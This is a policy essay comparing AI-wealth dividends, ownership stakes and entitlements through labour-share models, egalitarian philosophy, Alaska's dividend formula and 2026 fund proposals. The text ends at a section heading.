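# Sharing AI-generated wealth so that people accept it and keep their standing: dividends, ownership stakes and entitlements compared

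## Why sharing AI wealth is also a question of standing

Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, so that wages are no longer most people's main source of income. It does not exist yet, but if it is built, governments may have to distribute income by other means. Most proposals involve a cash dividend for everyone, an ownership stake for everyone, or a legal right to income and services. Economists tend to compare these proposals by how much money they would transfer and who would pay. Recipients also have reason to care how the money reaches them, because that affects their standing, meaning whether they and others regard them as equal members of society or as dependants.

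### How income could move from wages to capital

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. Nearly all the rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, equipment and software. The labour share of American nonfarm business income fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). On a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*). AI can have caused little of this decline, because the record low came before the AI boom had properly begun (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’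 share of America’s income is at a record low*). The decline so far is therefore poor evidence of what transformative AI would do, and predictions about that rest on theory.

Labour has kept a large share of income because machines have needed people to operate them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain this with hammers. A third hammer adds little for a person with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. Saving by the rich has therefore tended to push wages up. Trammell and Patel expect advanced robots to end this effect, because robots supply their own labour and adding more of them doesn't create a shortage of workers.

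Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the same idea into a small model. Production needs physical capital, and it needs instructions telling that capital what to do, which either people or AI can supply:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output, K is physical capital (including chips and robots), H is human cognitive work, and G combines human and AI instructions into one input. Wages depend on G. As long as AI remains a tool that people must direct, human thought stays scarce and labour keeps a substantial share of output. If AI completely takes over some essential tasks but not others, workers move into the remaining tasks and are paid well because they are scarce. Inequality may rise for longer in this case, but labour still ends up with a substantial share.

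The result reverses only when AI can replace people in every essential task. Firms can copy software onto whatever hardware exists, so instructions become abundant and hardware becomes the scarce input. In the limit, physical capital's share of income approaches one, so on this account the lasting income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. The shares going to labour and AI software approach zero, though AI companies may have a very profitable interval first.

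That matters for inequality because people own labour far more equally than they own capital. Everyone has one brain and cannot accumulate more. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for holdings of public stock. As of 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock at all. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all kinds of capital gained equally from automation, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to rise further than that calculation implies, because the poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in housing, which would contribute little to an automated economy.

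### How firm the forecast is

All of this is a forecast that depends mainly on AI fully substituting for human work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a precise version of this condition. More AI lowers the labour share if and only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above one. This elasticity measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative prices change. Wages have a different threshold, so they can rise while the labour share falls. In the paper's worked example, a 10% increase in AI capital raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, so workers earn slightly more but receive a smaller share of output.

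New kinds of work could keep workers' share of income from falling as far. In a 2026 simulation (*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*), that share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear, or about 60% if enough appear to offset those that machines take over.

In a later essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell raises a more radical objection to his own position. People may want some things, such as live music, because a human makes them. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one. As machines multiply and the population does not, extra machine-made goods eventually add almost no satisfaction, so buyers spend nearly everything on human-made goods. The labour share then heads towards 100%, even though nobody ever cared much about them. Trammell doubts that this will happen.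 Natural resources and patented goods will also stay scarce and compete for the same money. Rivals in war or in court can keep outspending each other. Concerts take up an audience's time, which would become more valuable as machine-made entertainment improves. He concedes that these arguments vary in rigour, and notes that a labour share propped up by a few star entertainers would not raise the typical wage.

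In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists as a group gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, they expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of wealth in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2025, according to the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). They expected labour force participation to fall only from 62.6% to 55%. So even in the fast scenario, they expected decades in which most adults still work or look for work and a growing minority does not. A sharing scheme would have to function in that mixed society long before work disappeared.

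### Four things a scheme can get right or wrong

Growiec and colleagues show that, if the income does shift, quite different policies could produce the same distribution of income. The state could give every person a share of productive capital, known as universal basic capital. Or it could leave capital with its present owners, tax what the capital earns, and use the revenue for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of income or work. If the payment keeps pace with capital income, people's after-tax incomes would be similar under both policies. But under the second, a narrow group would still own the machines, even with a tax rate close to 100%. That difference would not appear in income statistics, but people living under the two arrangements might feel it every day.

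A scheme for sharing AI wealth must first pay enough to live on, or it fails whatever its other merits. It also needs acceptance from recipients, who must be willing to claim the money, and from voters, who must be willing to keep the scheme going. The other two criteria are agency, the practical ability to choose and pursue one's own aims while living on the payment, and political voice, the willingness and power of citizens to press demands on government, including demands about the payment itself.

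An invented case shows how equal payments can leave people with different standing. Ruth and Colin are former bookkeepers who live on the same street, and each receives $1,800 a month. Every spring Ruth takes her bank statements to a benefits office, lists everyone who lives with her, and waits while an official decides whether she is poor enough to qualify. Colin holds a share in a public fund that owns part of the AI industry. His money arrives on the first of each month, and he doesn't have to answer any questions to get it.

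Ruth and Colin receive the same amount, but their payments may not be equally accepted. Ruth might put off applying or never apply, and a neighbour who grumbles about her cheque may see nothing odd in Colin's. Ruth also has less agency, because taking weekend work, building up savings or letting her brother move in could end her payment, while Colin can do all three without that worry. She may hesitate to complain in public about an office that keeps a file on her. But she has some political voice that Colin lacks, because she knows who decides her case and the law may give her a right of appeal. If the fund cuts its payout after a bad year, Colin may not even know whom to write to.

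The comparison is flawed because Ruth and Colin differ in several ways at once. Ruth has to prove she is poor and apply for her money, and she owns nothing, while Colin owns shares and is paid automatically. Ownership and the poverty test are separate choices, since many state pensions require no proof of poverty and a government could restrict Colin's shares to the poor. We therefore cannot tell from the story whether ownership protects standing or whether dropping the test would be enough. The story also does not show how much shame people in Ruth's position feel, which researchers have to measure.

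### Shameful revelation and equality between people

The philosophical argument behind Ruth's side of the story grew out of a dispute among egalitarians. Many of them held a view now called luck egalitarianism, that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. Applying that rule means deciding whose situation is due to bad luck and whose is due to choice. In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, the British philosopher Jonathan Wolff (1998) considered a person who cannot find work when jobs are plentiful. To get help, that person must show an official that they are unemployed because they lack talent. Wolff called this a shameful revelation, and he thought it a reason to prefer unconditional benefits even at some loss of fairness. In *Social Equality*, a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, he recalled that the problem came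 to him in the Thatcher years, when the British government was tightening its tests for unemployment benefit. It troubled him that an egalitarian theory would also send someone to the welfare office to "prove that I'm useless".

Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replied that people feel ashamed of lacking talent only if they think their worth depends on it, and that citizens of a truly egalitarian society would not think so. This is persuasive for an ideal society, but it gives little comfort to Ruth, whose neighbours may well judge people by what they earn.

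Transformative AI changes Wolff's example in a way that neither of them discusses. His claimant feels humiliated because others find jobs easily. Under full automation almost nobody would, so being out of work would reveal almost nothing about a person's talent. The shame he describes would probably be worst during the long mixed period, when some people have lost their occupations to machines while their neighbours still have theirs.

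The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson saw the problem in the relation between giver and receiver. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she imagined the letters that a "State Equality Board" might enclose with its compensation cheques. The letter to people without marketable talents explains that productive people have decided to let them share in what superior abilities have made. Leaving the letter out would not help, she argued, because everyone would still know the reasons for the payment, and those reasons express pity. In her view, equality is a matter of how people stand towards one another, and citizens should make claims on each other as equals, never by displaying their inferiority. After full automation, the owners of the robots could send the same letter to everyone else.

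Anderson would not necessarily give cash to everyone. She opens her article with positions that she thinks embarrass egalitarians, including Philippe Van Parijs's argument that the state should support able-bodied surfers who are unwilling to work. She wants all law-abiding citizens to be guaranteed effective access to the social conditions of their freedom. Her reasoning counts against making people grovel to qualify, but it does not favour one way of sharing wealth. In a later essay for the Social Science Research Council, *Durable Social Hierarchies*, she described three ways in which some people rank above others: they can order others about, they enjoy esteem while others meet contempt, or their interests count for more when third parties make decisions. A payment scheme can make any of these better or worse. An official's discretion over Ruth's income is an example of the first, and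 her neighbour's grumbling is a form of contempt.

### Three models of sharing

Under the dividend model, everyone receives an equal payment from common wealth but owns no asset. Under the ownership-stake model, people own income-earning assets, individually or through a public fund. Under the entitlement model, a person has a legal right to income, services or insurance because of citizenship, need or past contributions.

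| Model | Who holds title | Why the recipient has a claim | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | The state or a common fund | The wealth is common, and each person has an equal part in it | The legislature or the fund's trustees, who set the payout |
| Ownership stake | Each person, or a public fund on people's behalf | They own the asset that earned the money | Company boards and fund managers, through payouts; the legislature, through taxes and rules; the holder, if the rules allow a sale |
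| Entitlement | Nobody: the claim is against the state, not on an asset | The law grants it for citizenship, need or past contributions | The legislature, by amending the law, within any limits that courts impose |

Real proposals, such as current plans for AI wealth funds, mix dividends, ownership stakes and entitlements. Growiec and colleagues mention schemes in which governments or companies pay into a fund that invests in AI firms and distributes the returns to the population. If the fund sends everyone the same amount, recipients experience it as a dividend, although the public owns the shares. If the legislature also guarantees a minimum payment by law, recipients have an entitlement as well, and the fund's managers can't cut the payment below that minimum after a bad year.

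## The case for an equal dividend

Supporters of an equal dividend usually start by arguing that part of a country's wealth already belongs to everyone, so a government that pays it out equally is giving people what is theirs, and nobody has to plead hardship to get it. Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), applied this reasoning to farmland. People who want an AI dividend now make much the same argument about human knowledge.

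### Paine's ground-rent

Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, held that the earth was everyone's common property before anyone farmed it. Cultivation made the land about ten times as valuable, and because nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, the people who improved the land came to own both. He accepted that they deserved the value they had added, but they had also taken the soil, in which everyone else had a share from birth. He concluded that every owner of cultivated land owes the community a "ground-rent".

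The rent would go into a national fund. Everyone would receive £15 on turning 21, to make up in part for the lost inheritance, and £10 a year from the age of 50. The state would take a tenth of all property when its owner died, and on average about another tenth where it passed to distant relatives or strangers. He calculated the sums for England from the prime minister's estimate that the nation's property was worth £1.3 billion. About a thirtieth of that, £43 million, would change hands through death each year, and the levy would raise £5.67 million. This would cover £4 million for 400,000 older people and £1.35 million for 90,000 young adults, leaving some £317,000 for blind and disabled people under 50.

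Paine's plan differs somewhat from a modern dividend. It would have paid nothing to people between 22 and 49, and he intended the £15 as a start in life, enough for a young couple to buy a cow and some tools. Today's supporters share his reason for paying, that the money is "not charity but a right, not bounty but justice", and keep his rule that rich and poor should both receive it.

His argument also limits the public's claim to the value of the unimproved earth, which he put at a tenth of all property. Anyone who applies it to AI must therefore say what part of an AI company's value corresponds to the unimproved earth. For wealth other than land, he argued that people owe society part of whatever they accumulate beyond the work of their own hands, because nobody could get rich alone on an island.

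### Knowledge as soil, AI as oil

Developers train AI models on text, images, music and video that millions of people made, and they build on research that taxpayers funded. Many supporters of an equal dividend argue that this shared knowledge, like land, belongs to everyone. The signatories of The AI Pledge for Humanity, who include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Vernon Smith, call the gains from AI a "rightful inheritance" and promise to put part of their AI earnings towards an unconditional income for everyone.

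In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes a global fund that would send regular payments to individuals in every country. She also suggests that the rest of society could grant AI labs the broad copyright exemptions they want in exchange for a living income.

In *The New Commons* (2025), written for the think tank Capita, Jay Chaudhary compares AI with oil. He argues that people tolerate great fortunes because they see them as the reward for risky innovation. That justification still roughly fits the founders of social media companies, who profited from their users' data but did build the platforms. He expects it to fail once AI models design their own successors. If the ten-millionth round of automated improvement produces a hugely profitable invention, no one can claim it as a reward, because no one made it. He would treat AI as Alaska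 treats the oil under its land, as a resource that companies may exploit for profit while the public keeps a share.

Both arguments have a weakness. Novelists and new businesses also draw on common knowledge, yet they owe society only ordinary taxes for it. Supporters can answer that AI differs in scale, because a developer uses a vast part of what people have published and then sells a product that competes with the people who wrote it. The oil comparison is flawed because oil was in the ground before anyone drilled for it, while a self-improving model exists only because a company built its predecessor and pays for its chips. A farmer who owns a cow owns its calf, and an AI company could claim its models' inventions on the same principle.

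The knowledge argument also makes it hard to justify limiting the dividend to one country. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center* (Knight, 2026) reports a campaign speech in which Talarico said that if companies use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks". His plan would pay American citizens, but AI companies also trained on the work of Nigerians and Brazilians, and the argument is no basis for paying them less. Yelizarova's global version is more consistent, but it would be much harder to bring about.

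### Lost jobs and personal data are different reasons

Public discussion often mixes the inheritance argument with another one, that AI will take people's jobs and the state should compensate them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reasons in the second way. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him as writing that large and permanent job losses would probably require long-term income support "for a significant fraction of the labor force", and he names universal basic income as one way to provide it.

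The two reasons lead to different payments. Compensation for a lost job goes to the people who lost one, roughly in proportion to what they earned, and should stop when they find another, so an official has to check all of this. Paine called his £15 compensation too, but for a loss that everyone had suffered by being born after others had claimed the land, so nobody had to prove it. An inheritance claim would hold even if AI made fortunes without eliminating any jobs, and a bookkeeper who kept her job would receive as much as one who lost it. In the Capita essay, Chaudhary uses job losses only in a separate, practical case for cash, where he argues that nobody can blame people for not working when there is little work.

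Talarico's "royalty checks" suggest a further reason, which is to pay people for the data they supplied. A true royalty would vary with the contribution, so someone who had posted thousands of pages online would receive far more than someone who rarely used the internet, and a newborn would receive nothing. Vincent, Li and colleagues simulated such payments with well-known datasets and algorithms in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of “Data Dividends”*. They found that design choices that look harmless can concentrate the money severely and create disparities between demographic groups. An equal dividend avoids this problem by treating the knowledge as joint property, so the state does not have to trace who contributed what. But it gives up the feeling of having earned the money, which a royalty might provide.

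### How Alaska calculates its dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend since 1982 from a public fund built with oil money. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund* and state law set out the several steps involved in the payment.

Oil and mining companies pay royalties to the state. The constitution directs at least 25% of these into the fund's principal, which legislators cannot spend. The corporation invests the principal, and the income goes into a separate earnings account, which legislators can spend. This "net income" consists of share dividends, interest, rent and the profit on assets that the fund has sold, but not gains on assets it still holds. So the dividend comes from investment returns, not directly from oil royalties.

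Each year the formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years added together, as Anchorage Daily News' *Myths, misconceptions and the history of the Alaska PFD formula* (2019) explains. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, half of that amount goes to the dividend. The state then subtracts some costs and divides the rest by the number of eligible applicants:

Dividend per person = (½ × 0.21 × S − C) ÷ N

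S is the five-year total of net income, C is the deductions and N is the number of eligible applicants. The deductions include the cost of running the programme and dividends still due from earlier years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *About Us*.

Suppose the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualify. The formula takes 21%, which is $4.2 billion, and halves it to $2.1 billion. Each person gets $3,500 before deductions. Using five years of earnings also softens the effect of a bad year. If the fund had earned nothing in one of those years instead of $4 billion, the dividend would fall by a fifth, to $2,800.

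To qualify, a person must apply and have lived in Alaska for the whole qualifying year (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, 2021). An applicant's income doesn't affect eligibility.

The formula is still law, but since 2016 legislators have chosen the amount, as the reporter James Brooks explains. The governor's budget for fiscal year 2027 put the full formula dividend at about $3,650 a person, or $2.3 billion in all, according to a document from the Alaska Legislature. Legislators approved $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment for nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The combined $1,200 is too little to live on. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, reports a financial adviser's suggestion to spend a third, save a third and splurge the rest.

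### How large an AI dividend could be

To replace wages, an AI dividend would have to be many times larger than Alaska's. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI must become before a government could afford one. Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses as his yardstick a transfer of 11% of GDP, which would give every American adult $12,000 a year. He does not recommend that sum, and chose it because it is demanding and easy to understand. The government can fund a transfer if

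B/Y = Θ × (1 − c) × R

B/Y is the transfer as a share of GDP. R is the income, also as a share of GDP, earned by automated capital, meaning the machines, software and AI that do tasks in place of people. Θ is public capture, the share of that income the government obtains through taxes, public shareholdings or other claims. Nayebi sets it at 14.5%, based on the federal corporate income tax that American companies actually pay. c is the share of that income spent on running costs such as computing power, energy and safety work. He sets it at 60%, based partly on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins.

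In the model, R rises with AI capability, meaning productivity on the tasks that machines can do, with the level before AI set at 1. Those tasks are a fixed 42% of the total, and AI creates no new kinds of work. Under these assumptions, capability must reach about 5.6 to fund the full transfer if the government captures the same share as today, but only about 3.2 if it captures a third.

| Yearly transfer | Public capture | AI capability needed | Automated capital's income needed, as a share of GDP |
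|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP ($12,000 per adult) | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 11% of GDP ($12,000 per adult) | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 5% of GDP (about $5,500 per adult) | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% |
| 5% of GDP (about $5,500 per adult) | 33% | 1.9 | 38% |

The last column, which comes from solving the budget equation for R, is much less encouraging than the capability figures. In the first row, 0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.4) is 1.9, so automated capital would have to earn 190% of GDP, which is impossible. At today's public capture and the assumed running costs, no AI could fund $12,000 per adult, however productive it became. Even if automated capital earned all of GDP, the payment would be only 5.8% of GDP, or about $6,300 per adult.

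The 60% deduction may be too severe, because much of what an AI company spends on chips and electricity is income for the chipmaker and the power company, which governments can also tax. With no deduction, the full transfer would need automated capital to earn 76% of GDP at today's public capture, or 33% if the government captured a third. The income required therefore depends heavily on running costs, which Nayebi calls highly uncertain, and on how much income the government can collect. His main lesson is that raising public capture to about a third could substitute for a great deal of progress in AI.

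Even the full $12,000 is only $1,000 a month, a little over half of what Ruth and Colin receive in the invented example. Near-term payments would be smaller. The AI fund that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 would start by paying each person about $1,000 a year (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*).

### Why supporters expect no stigma

When everyone receives the same payment, collecting it reveals nothing about the person. A surgeon and an unemployed bookkeeper claim it in the same way, and neither has to show an official that they are poor or unemployable, a requirement Wolff found shameful. Paine wanted to pay rich and poor alike "to prevent invidious distinctions". Chaudhary, writing for Capita, adds that cash for everyone spares the state complicated eligibility rules and the offices that enforce them.

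Supporters also think the reason for the payment matters. In Anderson's thought experiment, the letter that came with the cheque expressed pity. A letter with a dividend could truthfully describe the payment as the recipient's share of something everyone owns together. Yelizarova and the signatories of The AI Pledge for Humanity insist, as Paine did, that the payment is not charity.

A government could adopt the equal payment without the reason for it. If it described the payment as relief for people whom AI has made useless, the pity would return. The distinction between rich and poor could also return, as it might have under Paine's own plan. He expected that many people with comfortable incomes would not take the money, and he proposed an "honorary register" in each district for those who put off claiming it. In a village, anyone who read the register could work out who needed the payment.

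### Cost, rich recipients and control

Cost is the obvious objection, and the figures above support it. Yelizarova replies that replacing labour across whole industries would create wealth that does not exist today, and that cheaper goods would make even a modest payment go further. She would begin with the poorest communities until there is enough money for everyone. Her argument about new wealth and cheaper goods is reasonable if AI develops as she expects, though cheap machine-made goods would not help much with rent. But while only the poorest communities received the payment, it would mark its recipients as poor, and supporters could no longer say that everyone gets it. The money would also have to cover more people if it were shared across borders, and Nayebi cautions that the country that taxes a leading AI company is not the only one with a legitimate claim on its profits.

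Critics also ask why a government should send money to millionaires. Paine answered that the inheritance belongs to each person on top of whatever else they own, so being rich is no reason to lose it. A more practical answer is that the rich would pay in far more than they received under his plan. A family with £500 of property would pay £50 into the fund when the head of the household died. Two children would get £30 between them on coming of age, and £10 a year each from the age of 50. A family with £50,000 would pay £5,000 for the same benefits. The tax and the payment should be judged together, and excluding the rich from the payment would mean checking everybody's income. This answer works only if the tax reaches the rich, which is hard to ensure when companies can move their profits abroad.

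The remaining objection is that a dividend gives people money but no control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he no longer believes fixed cash payments alone are enough and that he prefers schemes that give citizens a stake in AI, according to Knight. Yelizarova similarly points out that Alaskans have no formal ownership of their fund and that the state can reduce the payment when its budget is short.

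The AI Pledge for Humanity argues that an unconditional income gives people control where they most need it, over their own lives. It calls this "the power to say no". A worker can turn down unsafe conditions, and someone in an abusive relationship can afford to leave. The income would still help people leave abusive relationships under full automation, but workers' bargaining power depends on employers needing them. Once machines can do nearly everything, an employer loses little when a person refuses a job, so the income would give workers the most bargaining power while many people still work.

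Others reply that the public can control AI wealth without owning shares. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that taxing AI would do more than any other policy to make the public a co-owner of AI. On that view, people exercise control by voting for the legislators who set the tax and the payment. Alaska offers some support, since Brooks notes that from 2020 its legislators approved larger dividends in election years. But in 2026, also an election year, they approved $1,200, about a third of what the formula would have paid.

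## The case for ownership stakes

Alaska's fund belongs to the state, so when legislators pay less than the formula provides, residents can complain as voters but not as owners. Supporters of ownership stakes want everyone to own some of the assets that earn the money, so that people receive the income without anyone having to grant it.

Shareholders do not have to explain why they need their dividends, and few people look down on a retired couple for living on investments. Heirs with trust funds do attract some contempt, so owning assets does not fully protect a person's standing. Ownership can also bring power, because an owner may be able to sell the asset, borrow against it or vote on how a company is run. Supporters want to spread ownership soon because, once most income goes to a few owners, those owners will have the money and the motive to prevent it.

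### Meade, Rawls and the property-owning democracy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked what would happen if automation made output per worker very high but nearly all of it went to a few property owners. Unions or minimum wages could push pay up, but employers would then hire fewer people. A welfare state could tax the rich to support the poor, but he feared that very high tax rates would weaken the incentive to work and save. He preferred to spread property itself, in what he called a property-owning democracy. His main tool was a tax on gifts and inheritances that would give rich people a reason to leave their money to those who owned little. He also wanted the state to own part of the nation's capital and pay out the profit as an equal social dividend.

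Meade thought unequal ownership meant unequal power and status even where taxes had evened out incomes. People with property can live on it for a time, so they can turn down a bad job or stand up to an official. Ruth, who could lose her benefit if she built up savings, has no property to fall back on.

The American philosopher John Rawls took the idea of a property-owning democracy from Meade. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he contrasted it with welfare-state capitalism, which lets a small class own nearly all productive assets and then helps those who end up poor. He thought this class would control politics as well as the economy, and that some of the people receiving help might become a discouraged underclass with no part in public life. A property-owning democracy would spread capital and education from the start, so that citizens could manage their own affairs as equals. Rawls thought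 a liberal form of socialism could also satisfy his principles, so he objected to concentrated control of capital more than he favored private ownership of it.

Both men assumed that citizens would still work. Rawls counted education as one of the assets to spread, but if AI could do nearly all valuable work, education would earn people little. Capital would then matter more, and each person's stake would have to be far larger because it would have to replace a wage.

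### A stake in cash or coupons that nobody can sell

In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving young Americans who finished high school $80,000 each in early adulthood. An annual 2% tax on larger fortunes would pay for the grants at first, and recipients who could afford to would repay the money when they died. Like Paine's £15 at age 21, the stake would depend on citizenship, not need. Recipients could start a business, pay for college or waste it all. Invested at 5%, $80,000 yields only $4,000 a year, so the plan suits a society in which people mostly live on wages.

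*Give £10,000 universal minimum inheritance to all 25-year-olds*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes a Citizens' Wealth Fund. The public would own the fund collectively, and each person would receive a personal stake from it, a single payment of £10,000 at 25. Asset sales, new wealth taxes and some borrowing would finance the fund, which could have been worth £186 billion by 2029/30 if the government had started it in 2020/21.

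John Roemer, an American economist, worried that people would sell their stakes. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), he proposed that the state give every adult an equal number of coupons. Citizens would exchange them for shares in mutual funds, which would use them to buy shares in companies. Citizens would receive dividends and could move between funds, but nobody could buy shares or coupons with money, so the rich could not buy out the poor. Each person's coupons would return to the state at death.

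Roemer also had a political reason. An owner who receives a large part of a company's profit gains from pollution, or from a war that raises demand, and can spend heavily to block laws against them. If every citizen held a small and roughly equal share, nobody would gain enough from such harms to fight for them.

Meade and Roemer want partly incompatible things from ownership. Meade's owner is independent because he can draw on his capital in a crisis. Roemer keeps citizens equal by preventing them from doing this. Ackerman and Alstott choose freedom and accept that some people will lose their stake. Growiec and colleagues choose equality, arguing that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate their holdings.

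### Sharing ownership before the gains arrive

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose distributing shares in AI companies widely, which they call predistribution. Growiec and colleagues summarise the reasons for this proposal. If people already own part of the companies when the profits arrive, the state has less need for heavy capital taxes that might drive investment abroad. Broad ownership also insures people against uncertainty about how AI will develop. The shares may disappoint if AI proves only modestly useful, but people will still have wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should gain value when people can no longer rely on wages.

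The state must still get the shares from somebody. If it takes them, investors will treat that as a tax and may invest less if they expect it to happen again. If it buys them, it needs money. Giacomo Corneo, in *Progressive Sovereign Wealth Funds*, suggests that the state borrow, invest mainly in the world stock market and pay the net returns to citizens as a social dividend. This works as long as the shares earn more than the interest on the debt. Taxpayers bear the risk that they will not.

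### What universal basic capital changes in the model

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare cash and capital with an equation for disposable income. Without its terms for foreign ownership, one person's income is:

income = (1 − t₁) × r × k + (1 − t₂) × w × h + (1 − t₃) × p × a + T

Here k is the physical capital a person owns, h is the work they do and a is the AI software they own. One unit of each earns r, w and p respectively, taxed at rates t₁, t₂ and t₃, and T is an equal cash payment to everyone. Under full automation, the work and software terms become negligible compared with the capital term. Income is then roughly (1 − t₁) × r × k + T, so it depends on how much capital a person owns, how heavily the state taxes it and how large the payment is.

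A universal basic income increases transfers but leaves capital as concentrated as before, whereas universal basic capital changes how much capital each person owns. Suppose that ten people live on machines that earn $1 million a year. One of them owns 82% of the machines and the others own 2% each. The government can tax half of the machines' income and share out the revenue, or take half of the shares and distribute them equally.

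| Policy | Main owner's income | Income of each of the other nine | Main owner's share of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $820,000 | $20,000 | 82% |
| Half of capital income taxed, then shared equally | $460,000 | $60,000 | 82% |
| Half of the shares taken, then distributed equally | $460,000 | $60,000 | 46% |

Incomes are the same under the tax and the share transfer, but after the transfer the other nine together hold 54% of the machines and could outvote the main owner. Growiec and colleagues also speculate that owners who keep their capital would be more likely to evade the tax and to lobby for a universal basic income that grows more slowly than profits.

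They also find that a universal basic income has no effect on inequality until someone specifies who pays for it. This is true of the gap in dollars but not of relative incomes. If each of the ten people received $50,000 from outside the group, the gap would remain $800,000, but the main owner would have about 12 times as much as each neighbour instead of 41 times. The finding is therefore a weak argument against cash.

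The model leaves out much of what matters for standing and political voice, including votes, lobbying and elections. It also does not distinguish a share in a citizen's own name from one that a government fund holds. The three economists leave preferences, monopoly power and the causes of inequality unspecified and offer no quantitative forecasts. They note that universal basic capital could change how much people save and invest, but do not calculate the effect. The model implies that a country where foreigners own most of the machines would have little domestic capital to spread.

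Because the model predicts that the lasting income goes to hardware owners, a fund that owned only companies selling AI models could miss most of the gains.

### The stakes on offer in 2026

American politicians and companies have proposed several kinds of stake, and citizens would hold something different under each.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026)). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and The Decoder reports that the proceeds would go directly to citizens. OpenAI describes its ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory".

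On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the AI companies (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). He was still considering the idea on 1 November, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), in the conservative magazine The New American.

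In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The Irish Times article *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks about OpenAI's own 5% as early. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives the range as 1% to 5% and reports that the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year.

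The most detailed proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips and related equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock, and would owe the Treasury more shares whenever it issued stock after that. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Because the bill covers chips and robotics, it would give the Treasury a share of the hardware income that Growiec and colleagues expect to dominate, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone might not.

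The U.S. Senate's official record lists the bill as S. 4825, introduced on 18 June 2026. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and Sanders will have to introduce it again.

| Design | Who holds title | Who votes the shares | Can a citizen sell? | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A public fund | Left open | Left open | Proceeds go to citizens |
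| Trump's public stake | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly a share of returns |
| OpenAI's reported 5% offer | A government fund | Not settled | Not settled | Returns shared with citizens |
| Sanders bill | A Treasury trust fund | A seven-member commission | No | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves |
| Trump Accounts | The child | Managers of the index funds | Yes, from the year the child turns 18 | Withdrawals by the holder |

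### What the Sanders fund could pay

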